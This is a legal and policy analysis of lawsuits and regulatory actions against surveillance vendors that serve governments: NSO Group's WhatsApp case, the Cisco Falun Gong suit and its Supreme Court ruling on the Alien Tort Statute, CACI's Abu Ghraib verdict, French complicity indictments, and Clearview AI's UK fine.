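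Other American courts have been more open to immunity for private companies. In 2000 an appeals court in Virginia extended a contractor's immunity to an American company acting for a foreign state, and in 2021 an appeals court in Washington assumed, without explaining why, that common-law immunity might apply to private companies. Forrest doubted that the reasoning of the 2000 decision still holds. In January 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's case, leaving the question unsettled. NSO's claim to immunity through its government customers had failed, but it had delayed the case, which WhatsApp had filed more than three years earlier.

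### Liability and the missing source code

Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its Californian counterpart and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO had argued that its government clients, not the company, obtained any information from the phones. Hamilton rejected this argument because the federal act also covers anyone who conspires to commit the offence. The act has an exception for law enforcement, but NSO had not made even an initial showing that it applied to any of the targets. To do so, NSO would presumably have had to reveal who ordered the surveillance and why.

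The company's other main defence was that Pegasus took information from the phones and not from WhatsApp's servers, so it had not taken anything from the computers it was accused of misusing. Hamilton did not need to decide whether the act makes that distinction, because the details of each phone's operating system had travelled back through the servers.

NSO also resisted handing over its source code, citing Israeli government restrictions. Hamilton decided in 2023 that these restrictions did not excuse the company from producing information important to the case. NSO offered only the part of the code that installs Pegasus. After further orders, it produced code from a single server, which only Israeli citizens could view, and only in Israel. NSO suggested that WhatsApp could hire Israeli lawyers to look at it or ask the Israeli government for an export licence.

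Hamilton called this "simply impracticable" for a lawsuit in California. Records showed that Pegasus code had passed through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019, but without the source code nobody could tell how the software had selected them. As a sanction, Hamilton treated it as established that NSO had chosen those servers on purpose. That finding supported both the court's jurisdiction over NSO and the claim under California law, so in this case a foreign government's secrecy rules left the vendor worse off.

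### From $167 million to $4 million

In May 2025 a jury considered only how much NSO should pay. It awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation, the full amount requested, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. According to Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, this was the first American jury verdict against a commercial spyware company.

Hamilton cut the punitive award on 17 October 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). The jury's punitive award was more than 376 times the compensation, and the Constitution forbids grossly excessive punishment. Under appeals court precedent, the ratio can exceed nine to one only if the conduct was "particularly egregious" and the economic loss was small. Hamilton was not ready to call NSO's conduct particularly egregious, so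 the limit was nine times the $444,719 in compensation, or $4,002,471. Adding the compensation brings the total to $4,447,190. This is damages payable to WhatsApp, although press reports sometimes call it a fine.

NSO had wanted a ratio of no more than four to one and, according to SecurityWeek, argued for at most $1.77 million. Hamilton chose the top of the permitted range because the intrusions were repeated, deliberate and covert.

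NSO saved $163 million because of a ceiling that applies to any defendant, whoever its customers are. Its customers may still have mattered indirectly. Hamilton explained that courts had seen too few cases of unlawful electronic surveillance in the smartphone era, and that a "shared societal consensus" might emerge later. A criminal gang that sold stolen messages would probably have been easier to condemn than a company that sells to police forces, but the order does not mention NSO's customers at this point, so their influence is uncertain.

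Hamilton also barred the jury from hearing that some of the targets were journalists or activists, and she excluded press reports about good or bad uses of Pegasus. The rulings kept out the most damaging facts about NSO's customers, but also stopped NSO from presenting itself as a partner in fighting terrorism.

### An injunction that leaves governments out

The same order granted WhatsApp a permanent injunction. Hamilton found that money would not be enough, because NSO still had the software and the means to hide its use. When WhatsApp's lawyers asked NSO's head of research whether the company still tried to get round WhatsApp's security, he had answered, "this is our business". NSO warned that an injunction could force it to close.

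NSO also argued that the order would let one American court dictate surveillance methods to every country. WhatsApp had never asked for an order against NSO's foreign customers, and Hamilton told WhatsApp to exclude them expressly. They were not parties to the case, so the injunction could not have bound them. NSO must stop reverse-engineering WhatsApp, opening new accounts on it and developing or selling technology that uses it, and must delete the code it obtained. A foreign government could keep using a copy of Pegasus without breaching the order, though it would probably need NSO's help whenever WhatsApp changed its software.

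On the public interest, NSO called a former Indiana prosecutor to explain how encryption hampers investigations. The witness conceded never having seen Pegasus in use and knowing of its successes only from public sources such as newspaper articles. Because much of NSO's evidence was under seal, the company was relying on press reports of good uses while asking the judge to ignore press reports of abuse. Hamilton disregarded both, which left NSO with no evidence that anybody had used Pegasus for law enforcement within the United States. Customers who insist on secrecy may protect a vendor from awkward questions, but they also leave it with little evidence that its product does good.

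Hamilton also limited the order to WhatsApp, excluding Facebook and Instagram, because the evidence had concerned only WhatsApp. She dropped a requirement that NSO certify its compliance, which left WhatsApp to detect any breach itself.

In June 2026 Meta announced that WhatsApp had blocked new "spear phishing" attempts, messages designed to trick particular people, and had linked them to NSO, according to The News International's *Meta launches legal battle against NSO as US warns of Israeli spyware* (2026). Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt.

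Judge Hamilton refused on 16 October to hold NSO in contempt (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp relied on a Meta security engineer who had identified 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how the engineer had found them, because spyware makers could use the information to avoid detection. Contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, and Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding so much.

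Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Disclosure is a real risk to WhatsApp's methods, but courts can restrict sensitive evidence to the other side's lawyers and experts, so WhatsApp may have had a middle option between full publication and silence. A party that has to prove something is usually at a disadvantage if it keeps its evidence secret. In 2024 the court relaxed that rule, to NSO's detriment, only because NSO had disobeyed orders to produce its code.

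NSO has appealed against the findings of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*. The institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting WhatsApp in May 2026. In August NSO told the court that if any part of the judgment is overturned, a separate award of legal fees to WhatsApp should be overturned too, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026). The appeal is still pending, so even the reduced damages award is not final.

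### What governments could still do for NSO

NSO still benefited from selling to states after it lost its immunity claim. Although it named three customers in general terms, the case ended in a verdict without a public account of which government had ordered the surveillance of which person. WhatsApp could win without that account because its claims concerned its servers, but the judgment does not identify for victims who was spying on them.

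Israel helped more actively. Press investigations based on leaked files reported in July 2024 that Israeli officials had seized documents from NSO's offices in 2020 so that the company could not hand them over in the American case. That month, Amnesty International accused the Israeli government of trying to suppress revelations in the litigation. If the reports are accurate, the seizure may explain some of the gaps in NSO's disclosure, but Hamilton still sanctioned the company. NSO fared better in Spain. El País reported in January 2026 that Israel had blocked a judicial investigation into the use of Pegasus there. In both cases Israel acted as the government that controls NSO's exports, which gives it an interest in the company's secrets whether or not it is also a customer.

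NSO's appeal also argues that the injunction would deprive a potential customer, the US government, of Pegasus, which the company calls vital to keep investigators from "going dark", or losing access to encrypted messages. Hamilton's exclusion for foreign governments does not clearly help American agencies. But the FBI said in 2022 that it had tested Pegasus and never used it in an investigation, and no one has shown that the US government has relied on it.

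In a brief supporting WhatsApp, Access Now (2026) and ten other organisations reply that American agencies already have many lawful ways to gather intelligence. They add that any benefit from NSO is incidental and unreliable because the company acts against American interests, and they cite reports that its customers used Pegasus to hack US diplomats' phones.

The brief also casts doubt on NSO's claim to know little about its customers' work. At times the company has said it cannot get enough data to judge whether a customer misused Pegasus. Yet an employee told the New Yorker that staff received an immediate report of every phone hacked worldwide. If the employee was right, NSO could have done more to stop abuse than its description of itself as a mere supplier suggests. The brief comes from organisations that campaign against spyware, and the employee's remark is not a court finding, but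 NSO itself admitted in its 2021 transparency report that inadequate screening had led to human rights violations.

### The blacklist and the campaign to leave it

The heaviest regulatory action against NSO resulted from its sales to governments. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence, after finding that NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it to "maliciously target" officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. The department did not excuse NSO on the grounds that its customers were responsible for choosing the targets.

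The listing makes it harder for NSO to buy American technology and marks the company as a security risk, but it does not fine NSO or ban it from selling Pegasus. Hamilton also quoted the listing when deciding that an injunction against NSO would serve the public interest.

NSO has lobbied to get off the list, but The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that officials had turned it down. That October the company confirmed that American investors had acquired it, and in November David Friedman, the US ambassador to Israel during Donald Trump's first term, became its chairman. The new owners and chairman give NSO better access in Washington and a way to present Pegasus as a partly American product. They don't help its immunity claim, because the statute excludes private companies regardless of their investors' nationality.

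These efforts had not visibly succeeded by June 2026, when The News International still described the company as blacklisted. But such lobbying is hard to judge from outside, because a government can soften its attitude towards a vendor long before it changes a public list.

### The people whose phones were hacked

The people who owned the phones have done much worse in court than WhatsApp, which owned the servers. The phone owners' cases failed because of where they had sued, before any court decided whether NSO had wronged them.

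Carlos Dada and colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO Group in California in November 2022. Pegasus had infected staff phones at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, according to *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the journalists. In March 2024 Judge James Donato dismissed the suit as "entirely foreign", because it concerned Israeli software and journalists who worked mainly in El Salvador.

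A divided appeals court revived the journalists' lawsuit in July 2025. The Record's *Appeals court revives Salvadoran journalists’ lawsuit against NSO Group* explains that Donato had not properly considered the allegation that NSO created Apple accounts and used Apple's Californian servers for the attacks. On 30 September 2026 the trial court dismissed the case again, this time for lack of personal jurisdiction, meaning it had no power over NSO in this dispute. The journalists intend to appeal.

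Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, sued NSO in Virginia. She alleged that Pegasus had infected two of her phones just before she moved into her husband's flat there, according to The Record's *Judge tosses Khashoggi widow's lawsuit against NSO Group*. A judge dismissed the suit in 2023. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2025, accepting that someone might have intercepted her data in Virginia but finding that NSO had not directed its conduct at the state, according to MLex's *NSO gets dismissal of journalist's widow's Pegasus spyware case affirmed* (2025). A third suit failed in 2024 because the plaintiff was a Dutch citizen who had been living in the Caribbean during the alleged attacks.

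When NSO cited these dismissals against WhatsApp, Hamilton thought the key difference was the plaintiffs' citizenship and residence. WhatsApp was an American company based in the court's own district. None of the three dismissals granted NSO immunity for serving governments, and a foreign company that hacked foreigners for private clients might have won dismissal on the same ground. But governments most often watch people in or from their own countries, so the victims of a vendor that sells to foreign states will tend to have weak links to the United States.

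Those links can be strong enough. In August 2025 a federal judge in Oregon ruled in an *Opinion and Order* (2025) that a suit against DarkMatter, another spyware company, passed the jurisdiction test. The plaintiff had alleged that the company attacked her phone while she was in the United States, and there were other connections.

### Did WhatsApp win because it was Meta's?

Maria Villegas Bravo of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, titled an article *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025). The WhatsApp verdict supports this hopeful view, but one verdict is weak evidence for a general rule, and so far plaintiffs have struggled to get courts to reach the merits.

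Money helped WhatsApp, which has been litigating since 2019, through an immunity appeal, a long dispute over source code, a trial and now another appeal. Few individuals could pay for that. But the El Faro journalists kept their case going for nearly four years with experienced lawyers from a well-known institute and a private firm, and more money would not have changed the fact that they lived outside California.

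Apple is a better comparison, because it was as rich as Meta and was suing NSO in the same California court district. El Faro reports that Apple dropped its case in September 2024 because it feared the litigation would expose information it used against spyware. WhatsApp faced the same problem in the contempt dispute and lost. Even a rich company with its own technical evidence is therefore not guaranteed a result.

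WhatsApp's servers probably made the greatest difference to its case. They connected the attack to California, gave WhatsApp records of what had passed through them, and made WhatsApp itself the victim of unauthorised access. WhatsApp could also sue for breach of its terms of service. It could prove its loss from the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, without identifying any government client.

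That advantage also limited what the case could achieve. The compensation went to WhatsApp, and the trial did not address how the surveillance had affected the people targeted. The El Faro journalists had instead asked for an order requiring NSO to return and delete the information taken from their phones and to name the client that had wanted it. The dismissal in September left both requests undecided.

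## Cisco: suing a supplier for what Chinese security services did

WhatsApp could sue NSO over NSO's own intrusion into its servers. The Falun Gong practitioners who sued Cisco Systems, a Californian maker of networking equipment, had a harder case because they alleged that Chinese officials, not Cisco, had detained or tortured them or their relatives. They wanted an American court to hold Cisco responsible for helping.

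### The Golden Shield

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that began in China in the 1990s. The Chinese Communist Party outlawed its organisations in 1999 and called for a violent campaign, or *douzheng*, against them. According to the practitioners' account, which Justice Sotomayor summarised in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the Party then wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to track members online and collect their addresses, internet histories, and financial and family details. They say Chinese engineers did not yet know how to build one, so the Party invited American companies to submit designs.

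According to the complaint, Cisco's chief executive met China's president and supported the aims of the campaign, and at Chinese trade shows the company handed out brochures promoting its services as useful against Falun Gong. The Party selected Cisco in 2001. Cisco engineers in the United States then allegedly built a system that recognised patterns in Falun Gong internet activity, identified individual users and monitored them in real time. The practitioners say Cisco later added video surveillance that was used with facial recognition to identify people at protests. They also say interrogators used the stored information, including details about prisoners' families, to force prisoners to renounce their beliefs.

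Cisco has denied customising its products for censorship or repression. No court has tested that denial or the plaintiffs' allegations, because the case never got past the stage at which judges assume the allegations are true and decide only whether the law allows the claim.

### Two statutes with different gaps

The practitioners sued in 2011, mainly under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. Congress passed the statute after attacks on foreign diplomats in the United States embarrassed the young country. It gives federal courts jurisdiction (the power to hear a case) when a foreigner sues over a tort (a civil wrong) "committed in violation of the law of nations". But it does not create a cause of action, which is a right to sue for a particular wrong.

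Hardly anyone used the Alien Tort Statute for almost two centuries. In 1980 an appeals court allowed a suit over the torture and killing of a Paraguayan teenager, and other victims of abuses abroad began to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court cautiously accepted that judges could recognise new claims. A plaintiff had to show that the rule of international law was about as definite and widely accepted as the three offences familiar in 1789: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conducts (official promises of safe passage). The plaintiff also had to persuade the court that allowing the claim would be prudent. Later rulings excluded foreign companies and conduct that took place entirely abroad. The Falun Gong practitioners still had a chance because Cisco was American and had allegedly done much of the work in San Jose.

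The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 gives both US citizens and foreigners a right to sue. But it applies only to an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under the authority of a foreign nation, so it can't be used against a company. One practitioner, an American citizen, therefore used it to sue two Cisco executives.

Both sets of claims relied on aiding and abetting liability, which makes people responsible for knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. Nobody alleged that Cisco's staff had tortured anyone themselves. In 2014 Judge Edward Davila dismissed the case, finding that the complaint did not meet the international standard for aiding and abetting and that the 1991 act did not cover accomplices, Courthouse News reported.

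Two of three appeals judges revived most of the case in 2023. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that the practitioners had plausibly alleged "essential technical assistance" from a company aware that torture and other grave abuses were substantially likely. The third judge, Morgan Christen, objected to the claims under the 1789 statute. According to the summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), she thought liability for helping the Chinese government abuse Chinese nationals in China was inconsistent with the statute's purpose. To rule against Cisco, a court would first have to find that the Communist Party and China's Ministry of Public Security had broken international law, and she feared the effect on relations with Beijing. This concern about foreign relations applies more strongly when the foreign customer is more powerful.

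### The Supreme Court closes the 1789 statute to new claims

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco. The company had asked for a categorical bar on aiding-and-abetting suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026). Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, went further and held that courts may not create any new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. If a victim cannot use the statute to sue the torturer, there is no liability for helping the torturer either.

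Barrett's main reason was that Congress, not the courts, should decide who may sue. The Court has become much stricter about creating claims since 2004, and it now refuses if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want the claim. Barrett thought there is always such a reason in suits under the 1789 statute, because they risk harming foreign policy. Even a case against an American company usually requires a court to examine terrible acts by foreigners or their governments. She added that Congress had already written a narrower remedy in 1991, and that the Supreme Court had never created a claim under the 1789 statute.

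FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* notes that the vote on the 1991 act was 8–1. Barrett wrote that to "subject" people to torture is to cause them to undergo it, whereas an accomplice may be one or more steps removed from the torturer. Congress has expressly included aiding and abetting in other laws but not in this one. Justices Kagan and Jackson, who dissented on the 1789 statute, agreed with the result on the 1991 act.

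Sotomayor replied that the text of the Alien Tort Statute does not mention piracy or ambassadors either. She saw no reason to exclude torture if courts can hear those claims without express words from Congress. She also cited a 1792 opinion in which Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, accepted that the statute would cover suits over Americans' abduction of enslaved people from Spanish and French territory. Those abductions fit none of the three traditional offences.

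Sotomayor wanted judges to assess foreign policy concerns case by case. In this case, American presidents and Congress had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years. China was not a defendant and had not filed an objection, although it had filed one in an earlier suit against Chinese officials. She also argued that the statute had not overwhelmed the courts, citing a study that counted 300 suits in its history up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

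Sotomayor has the better argument about this lawsuit, because it is hard to see how it would have conveyed anything to China that Washington had not already said publicly. The US government's decision to file a brief supporting Cisco weakens her position. But the government argued that aiding-and-abetting suits would always endanger foreign policy, and that general claim does not show that this suit would have. Barrett's reading of the 1991 act is more natural. Sotomayor would have applied the act to a company that equips a torture chamber, and many people would share that moral judgement, but "subjects" is an odd word for what a supplier does.

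### A general rule that mostly helps suppliers to states

The ruling gives vendors no special protection for serving a government. It would also bar a claim under the 1789 statute against a company accused of helping a private slave trader. China's immunity never extended to Cisco.

In practice, though, the Court's decision mostly benefits vendors with state customers. When a security service abuses somebody, its own officers make the arrest and carry out the interrogation, so the victim can usually sue the company that supplied the database only by alleging complicity. Vendors that sell the same database to supermarkets are seldom accused of complicity in torture, so they have less to gain from the decision.

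The customer's identity also mattered to the reasoning because it raised foreign policy concerns. The Washington Legal Foundation (2016), which filed a brief for Cisco in the Supreme Court, had argued a decade earlier that the suit would draw judges into the US government's decision to allow sales of internet security software to China. Under this argument, a vendor gets some protection when its own government has allowed the sale, even if the customer is a foreign government.

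An American contractor relying on the *Boyle* defence wants to show that it built exactly what the government specified, but in a complicity case, building to a repressive agency's specifications is evidence that the supplier knew the purpose. A maker of standard routers could plausibly say that it had no idea who would misuse them, but a company that wrote software to recognise members of a banned religion could not. This difference no longer matters under the 1789 statute, because since the Supreme Court's ruling neither company can be liable under it for aiding torture.

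The law firm Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* warns that the decision removes a possible deterrent, since some earlier defendants paid millions of dollars to settle. The deterrent was probably already weak for technology companies. Cisco litigated for fifteen years but never had to defend its conduct at trial.

### The verdict against CACI

The Cisco ruling soon undid the $42 million verdict that three Iraqis had won against CACI over torture at Abu Ghraib. Their suit began with 20 claims under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 and state tort law, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). Only two remained at trial, conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and both relied on the Alien Tort Statute.

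The first jury could not agree on a verdict in April 2024. In November 2024, a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict*, 2026).

CACI had claimed to share the government's immunity. The appeals court rejected that claim in March 2026, holding that a contractor must prove specific government authorisation, as Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind* explains. CACI had also sued the United States for reimbursement of anything it had to pay. The court upheld the verdict but set aside the trial court's judgment on reimbursement, so the government might still have had to share the cost.

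CACI asked for a rehearing. After the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco, the appeals judges told both sides to file briefs on how that decision affected the case. The Iraqis argued that their claims still qualified because they corresponded to piracy. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), they compared CACI to pirates who sought profit, acted cruelly and without a sovereign's authority, and operated beyond any foreign state's jurisdiction. The judges had used the phrase "modern-day pirates" in March.

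The comparison failed on 28 August 2026, when the Fourth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* and ordered the case dismissed. Judge Quattlebaum added in a separate opinion that piracy means robbery on the high seas and that the plaintiffs had never pleaded it. CACI's demand for reimbursement ended because the company no longer had anything to pay.

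The Iraqis lost even though CACI's conduct was much closer to the abuse than Cisco's. A jury had found that CACI took part in a conspiracy, not merely that it sold equipment to the people responsible. Because the March opinion was withdrawn, its ruling on government authorisation is no longer precedent, although the Supreme Court's decision against GEO Group still limits similar arguments. CACI owes the three men nothing unless the Supreme Court restores the verdict, which they asked it to do on 30 November, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026).

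### Other ways to reach a supplier

The Falun Gong practitioners still have state-law claims, which the three Iraqis had lost by the time of their trial. The practitioners' original complaint also accused Cisco of assault, battery and false imprisonment under state law, but Davila declined to hear those claims in 2014 after dismissing the federal ones. The practitioners now argue that the Alien Tort Statute still lets federal courts hear a foreigner's suit when state law supplies the right to sue. Cisco replies that they raised this too late and that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear such claims. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief supporting the practitioners, reports that both sides filed briefs on 2 September 2026.

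If Cisco wins this point, the practitioners would have to sue in state court. In any state, a judge may have to choose between Californian and Chinese law. Many states apply the law of the place with the most significant relationship to the dispute, according to International Rights Advocates' *Human Rights Under State Law*. The engineering took place in California but the arrests took place in China, so it is not obvious which law would apply. Chinese law would probably hurt the practitioners' case badly.

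Congress could settle the matter by adding liability for aiding and abetting to the 1991 act. It did something similar in 2016, when it expressly allowed suits against those who knowingly help certain terrorist attacks. A suit accusing pharmaceutical companies of aiding a Hezbollah-linked militia in Iraq has survived in the lower courts, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court asked for the US government's view of it, according to Law360's *Justices Seek US View On Pharma's Iraq Terror Liability*. However, the terrorism law seldom helps victims of a police force, because it requires the involvement of an organisation the United States has designated as terrorist.

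Export controls can stop a sale before anyone gets hurt, and officials can impose them without anyone having to sue. But they can also give a vendor an excuse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) stressed that Cisco had sold networking hardware and software to Chinese police lawfully under Commerce Department regulations. That is a reasonable point about whether Cisco broke export law, but it does not answer the allegation that Cisco knew what the police would do, since an official who allows a category of exports may know nothing about a particular company's design work.

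Criminal law in other countries offers another way to hold suppliers accountable. French law punishes complicity in crimes generally, so prosecutors do not need a special provision for people who help torturers. In 2011, the year the practitioners sued Cisco, the human rights federation FIDH and the French League for Human Rights filed a complaint about Amesys, a French company that had sold surveillance technology to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. In November 2017 they filed another about sales to Egypt by Nexa Technologies. According to FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*, this complaint followed a report in the magazine *Télérama* that the Amesys business had changed its name and shareholders to sell to the new Egyptian government.

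Investigating judges indicted executives of both businesses in June 2021. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt & Libya* dates the disputed sales to 2007 for Libya and 2014 for Egypt, and reports that the judges also began examining sales to Saudi Arabia. SecurityWeek reported that Nexa's head, Olivier Bohbot, was among those charged with complicity in torture and forced disappearances. The judges indicted Nexa itself later that year, according to the Resource Centre.

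Selling to a state increased these companies' legal risk. A company that sold network monitoring tools to an ordinary business might face a privacy complaint, but would be unlikely to be charged with complicity in torture. French judges were also willing to examine the conduct of foreign governments, whereas the American justices had treated the need to do so as a reason for courts not to get involved.

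A French indictment is an early step, however. It means an investigating judge has found serious or consistent evidence of involvement, and a decision on whether to hold a trial comes later. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed the indictments of Amesys and its executives over Libya but cancelled those of two employees, FIDH reported. By then, eleven years after the complaint, Amesys had not stood trial.

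## Clearview AI: police customers as a defence against privacy law

The Falun Gong practitioners had to connect Cisco to abuses by Chinese officials. A privacy regulator has an easier task, because privacy law governs what a company itself does with personal data, whether or not a customer later harms anyone. Clearview AI, the American facial recognition company, has argued that privacy law does not apply to it, partly because it works for the police.

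### From a photograph to a list of numbers

Clearview's programs copy photographs from public websites, along with the web address, any caption and, on social media, the name and description on the profile. According to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the main British decision on the company, software then discards pictures without faces, and a machine learning algorithm produces a vector for each remaining face, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Similar faces have similar coordinates, and the system stores them close together so that it can find them quickly.

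Suppose a vector had only two numbers, and a police officer uploads a photograph whose vector is (0.30, 0.70). A stored face at (0.31, 0.69) is about 0.01 away and counts as a match, while one at (0.80, 0.10) is about 0.78 away and does not. Real vectors are much longer but are compared in the same way.

The officer sees up to 120 matches in order of similarity, each with a link to the page it came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle marks a weaker one. The officer, not the system, decides whether two pictures show the same person, and a mistake can lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

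By October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. Clearview's own general crawler skips websites that instruct search engines not to crawl them. Some crawlers run by its outside suppliers ignore such instructions, though neither they nor Clearview's crawler can access password-protected pages.

Clearview used to have private customers too, but by its own account it dropped them all in about March 2021, Biometric Update reported. A few British clients had also tried its service, running 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020. When the British regulator acted in 2022, Clearview had no British customers left and served police forces, security agencies and their contractors in the United States and in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama.

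### A fine, and a win that Clearview had not asked for

In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined Clearview £7,552,800 and issued an enforcement notice. The Commissioner found that the company had broken rules on the lawful use of personal data, on biometric data and on telling people what data a company holds about them.

These rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that Britain kept in similar form after leaving the Union. The GDPR's territorial scope (the places and people it covers) includes companies based abroad if their use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Its material scope (the kinds of activity it covers) excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law".

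Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which considered only whether the Commissioner had the power to act. In October 2023 it decided that Clearview was within the law's territorial scope, because police used the search results to track people and predict where they would be, and could not have done so without the database. But it also found that Clearview was outside the law's material scope, so it cancelled the fine. The tribunal accepted unchallenged evidence from the company's general counsel that every customer did law enforcement or national security work. It reasoned that foreign governments' own activities lay outside EU law because one government should not try to control another.

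The tribunal did not explain why an exclusion for foreign governments should also cover a company that sells to them. Clearview won on this ground without having argued it. Its barrister, Anya Proops, later confirmed that the company's case on jurisdiction had concerned territorial scope.

The regulator played down the defeat, describing the ruling as covering "a specific exemption around foreign law enforcement", according to Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First Tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view*. That was accurate, but all of Clearview's business fell within the exemption at the time.

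### Why the vendor did not merge with its customers

The Commissioner appealed, and three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling on 6 October 2025. This time Clearview did rely on its customers' status, though more cautiously than NSO Group had, as it did not claim to be a state or the agent of one. Proops argued that Clearview's work became part of its customers' work during a search, because the officer's upload and the company's search were "two sides of the same coin". Proops also argued that a regulator that restricted the company would be regulating foreign governments "by the back door".

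The judges thought this account left out most of what Clearview does. The company builds its database before any customer asks about anyone, and Proops accepted that there was no overlap with customers at that stage. During a search, the customer alone uploads the photograph, and Clearview alone then searches the database. Both contribute to the result, but the judges found them no more merged than the parties to any other deal that involves exchanging electronic data.

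Clearview also relied on conflicting accounts of its relationship with its customers. It argued that its processing was unrelated to their monitoring, stressing that it was independent of them and did not know what they did with the results. But to share their exclusion from the law, it had to say that its work was inseparable from theirs.

The judges agreed with Privacy International, a British campaign group that had joined the case, that the exclusion's phrase "outside the scope of Union law" refers only to powers that EU member states kept for themselves. They compared the EU to a members' club, whose rules have no reason to deal with people who never joined. International law protects foreign governments separately. That protection can extend to a private company that acts as a state's servant or agent, or otherwise exercises sovereign authority. Nobody had cited any legal authority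 extending it to an independent business that sells a service commercially.

Some of Clearview's customers were private contractors. Clearview had to prove that those contractors exercised sovereign authority, and the judges found its evidence too vague.

The 2023 ruling had already held that Clearview helped to determine the purpose of each search by allowing its service to be used only for police and security work. That made Clearview a joint controller, meaning it shared legal responsibility for the search with the customer.

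The Upper Tribunal also held that Clearview itself monitors people. The judges agreed with the Commissioner's lawyers that a hotel that records its lobby is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the footage. Clearview likewise gathers and sorts information so that somebody can use it later. The evidence included its pictures of one man drinking alcohol, performing an identifiable song, carrying a handgun, posing for police mugshots and appearing with a child. The company had organised these before any customer needed to ask about him.

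Clearview's argument that regulating it would indirectly regulate foreign governments has some merit. If it had to delete British faces, a detective in Brazil would get less complete results. But almost any rule for a supplier affects its customers. A safety standard for a car factory also changes what foreign police forces drive, and few people would call that interference in their policing. Clearview's better objection is that it has no office or customers in Britain, but a foreign company with only private customers could make the same objection.

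The Commissioner also warned that if the 2023 reasoning applied to a sale to British police, the police would have to follow a separate set of data rules for law enforcement, but Clearview, which is not a police body, would not have to follow any data rules. The judges did not need to decide whether the Commissioner was right.

### The Court of Appeal hearing

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the substance of Clearview's appeal against the fine and the notice, on the basis that the Commissioner had the power to issue them. In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal further, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The hearing on 19–21 October 2026 was for that further appeal, not the case sent back to the First-tier Tribunal.

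*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports Privacy International's account of the three issues before the judges: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work is related to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states puts that work outside the law's scope. Privacy International argues that the third issue matters only if Clearview is not itself monitoring anyone. If it is, the group says, the appeal must fail, because the company does not claim a state's protection for its own activities.

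Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The Court of Appeal had published no judgment by early December 2026, and there was no sign of a decision in the returned case. More than four years after the fine, no British tribunal has ruled on whether Clearview broke the law.

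Only part of this delay is due to Clearview's customers, because any foreign company could have disputed the law's territorial scope. But Clearview won in 2023 only because of who its customers were, and the Commissioner needed two years to get that ruling reversed.

### Fines that Clearview has not paid

Regulators in continental Europe imposed larger fines. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was obeying the 2022 decision, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million.

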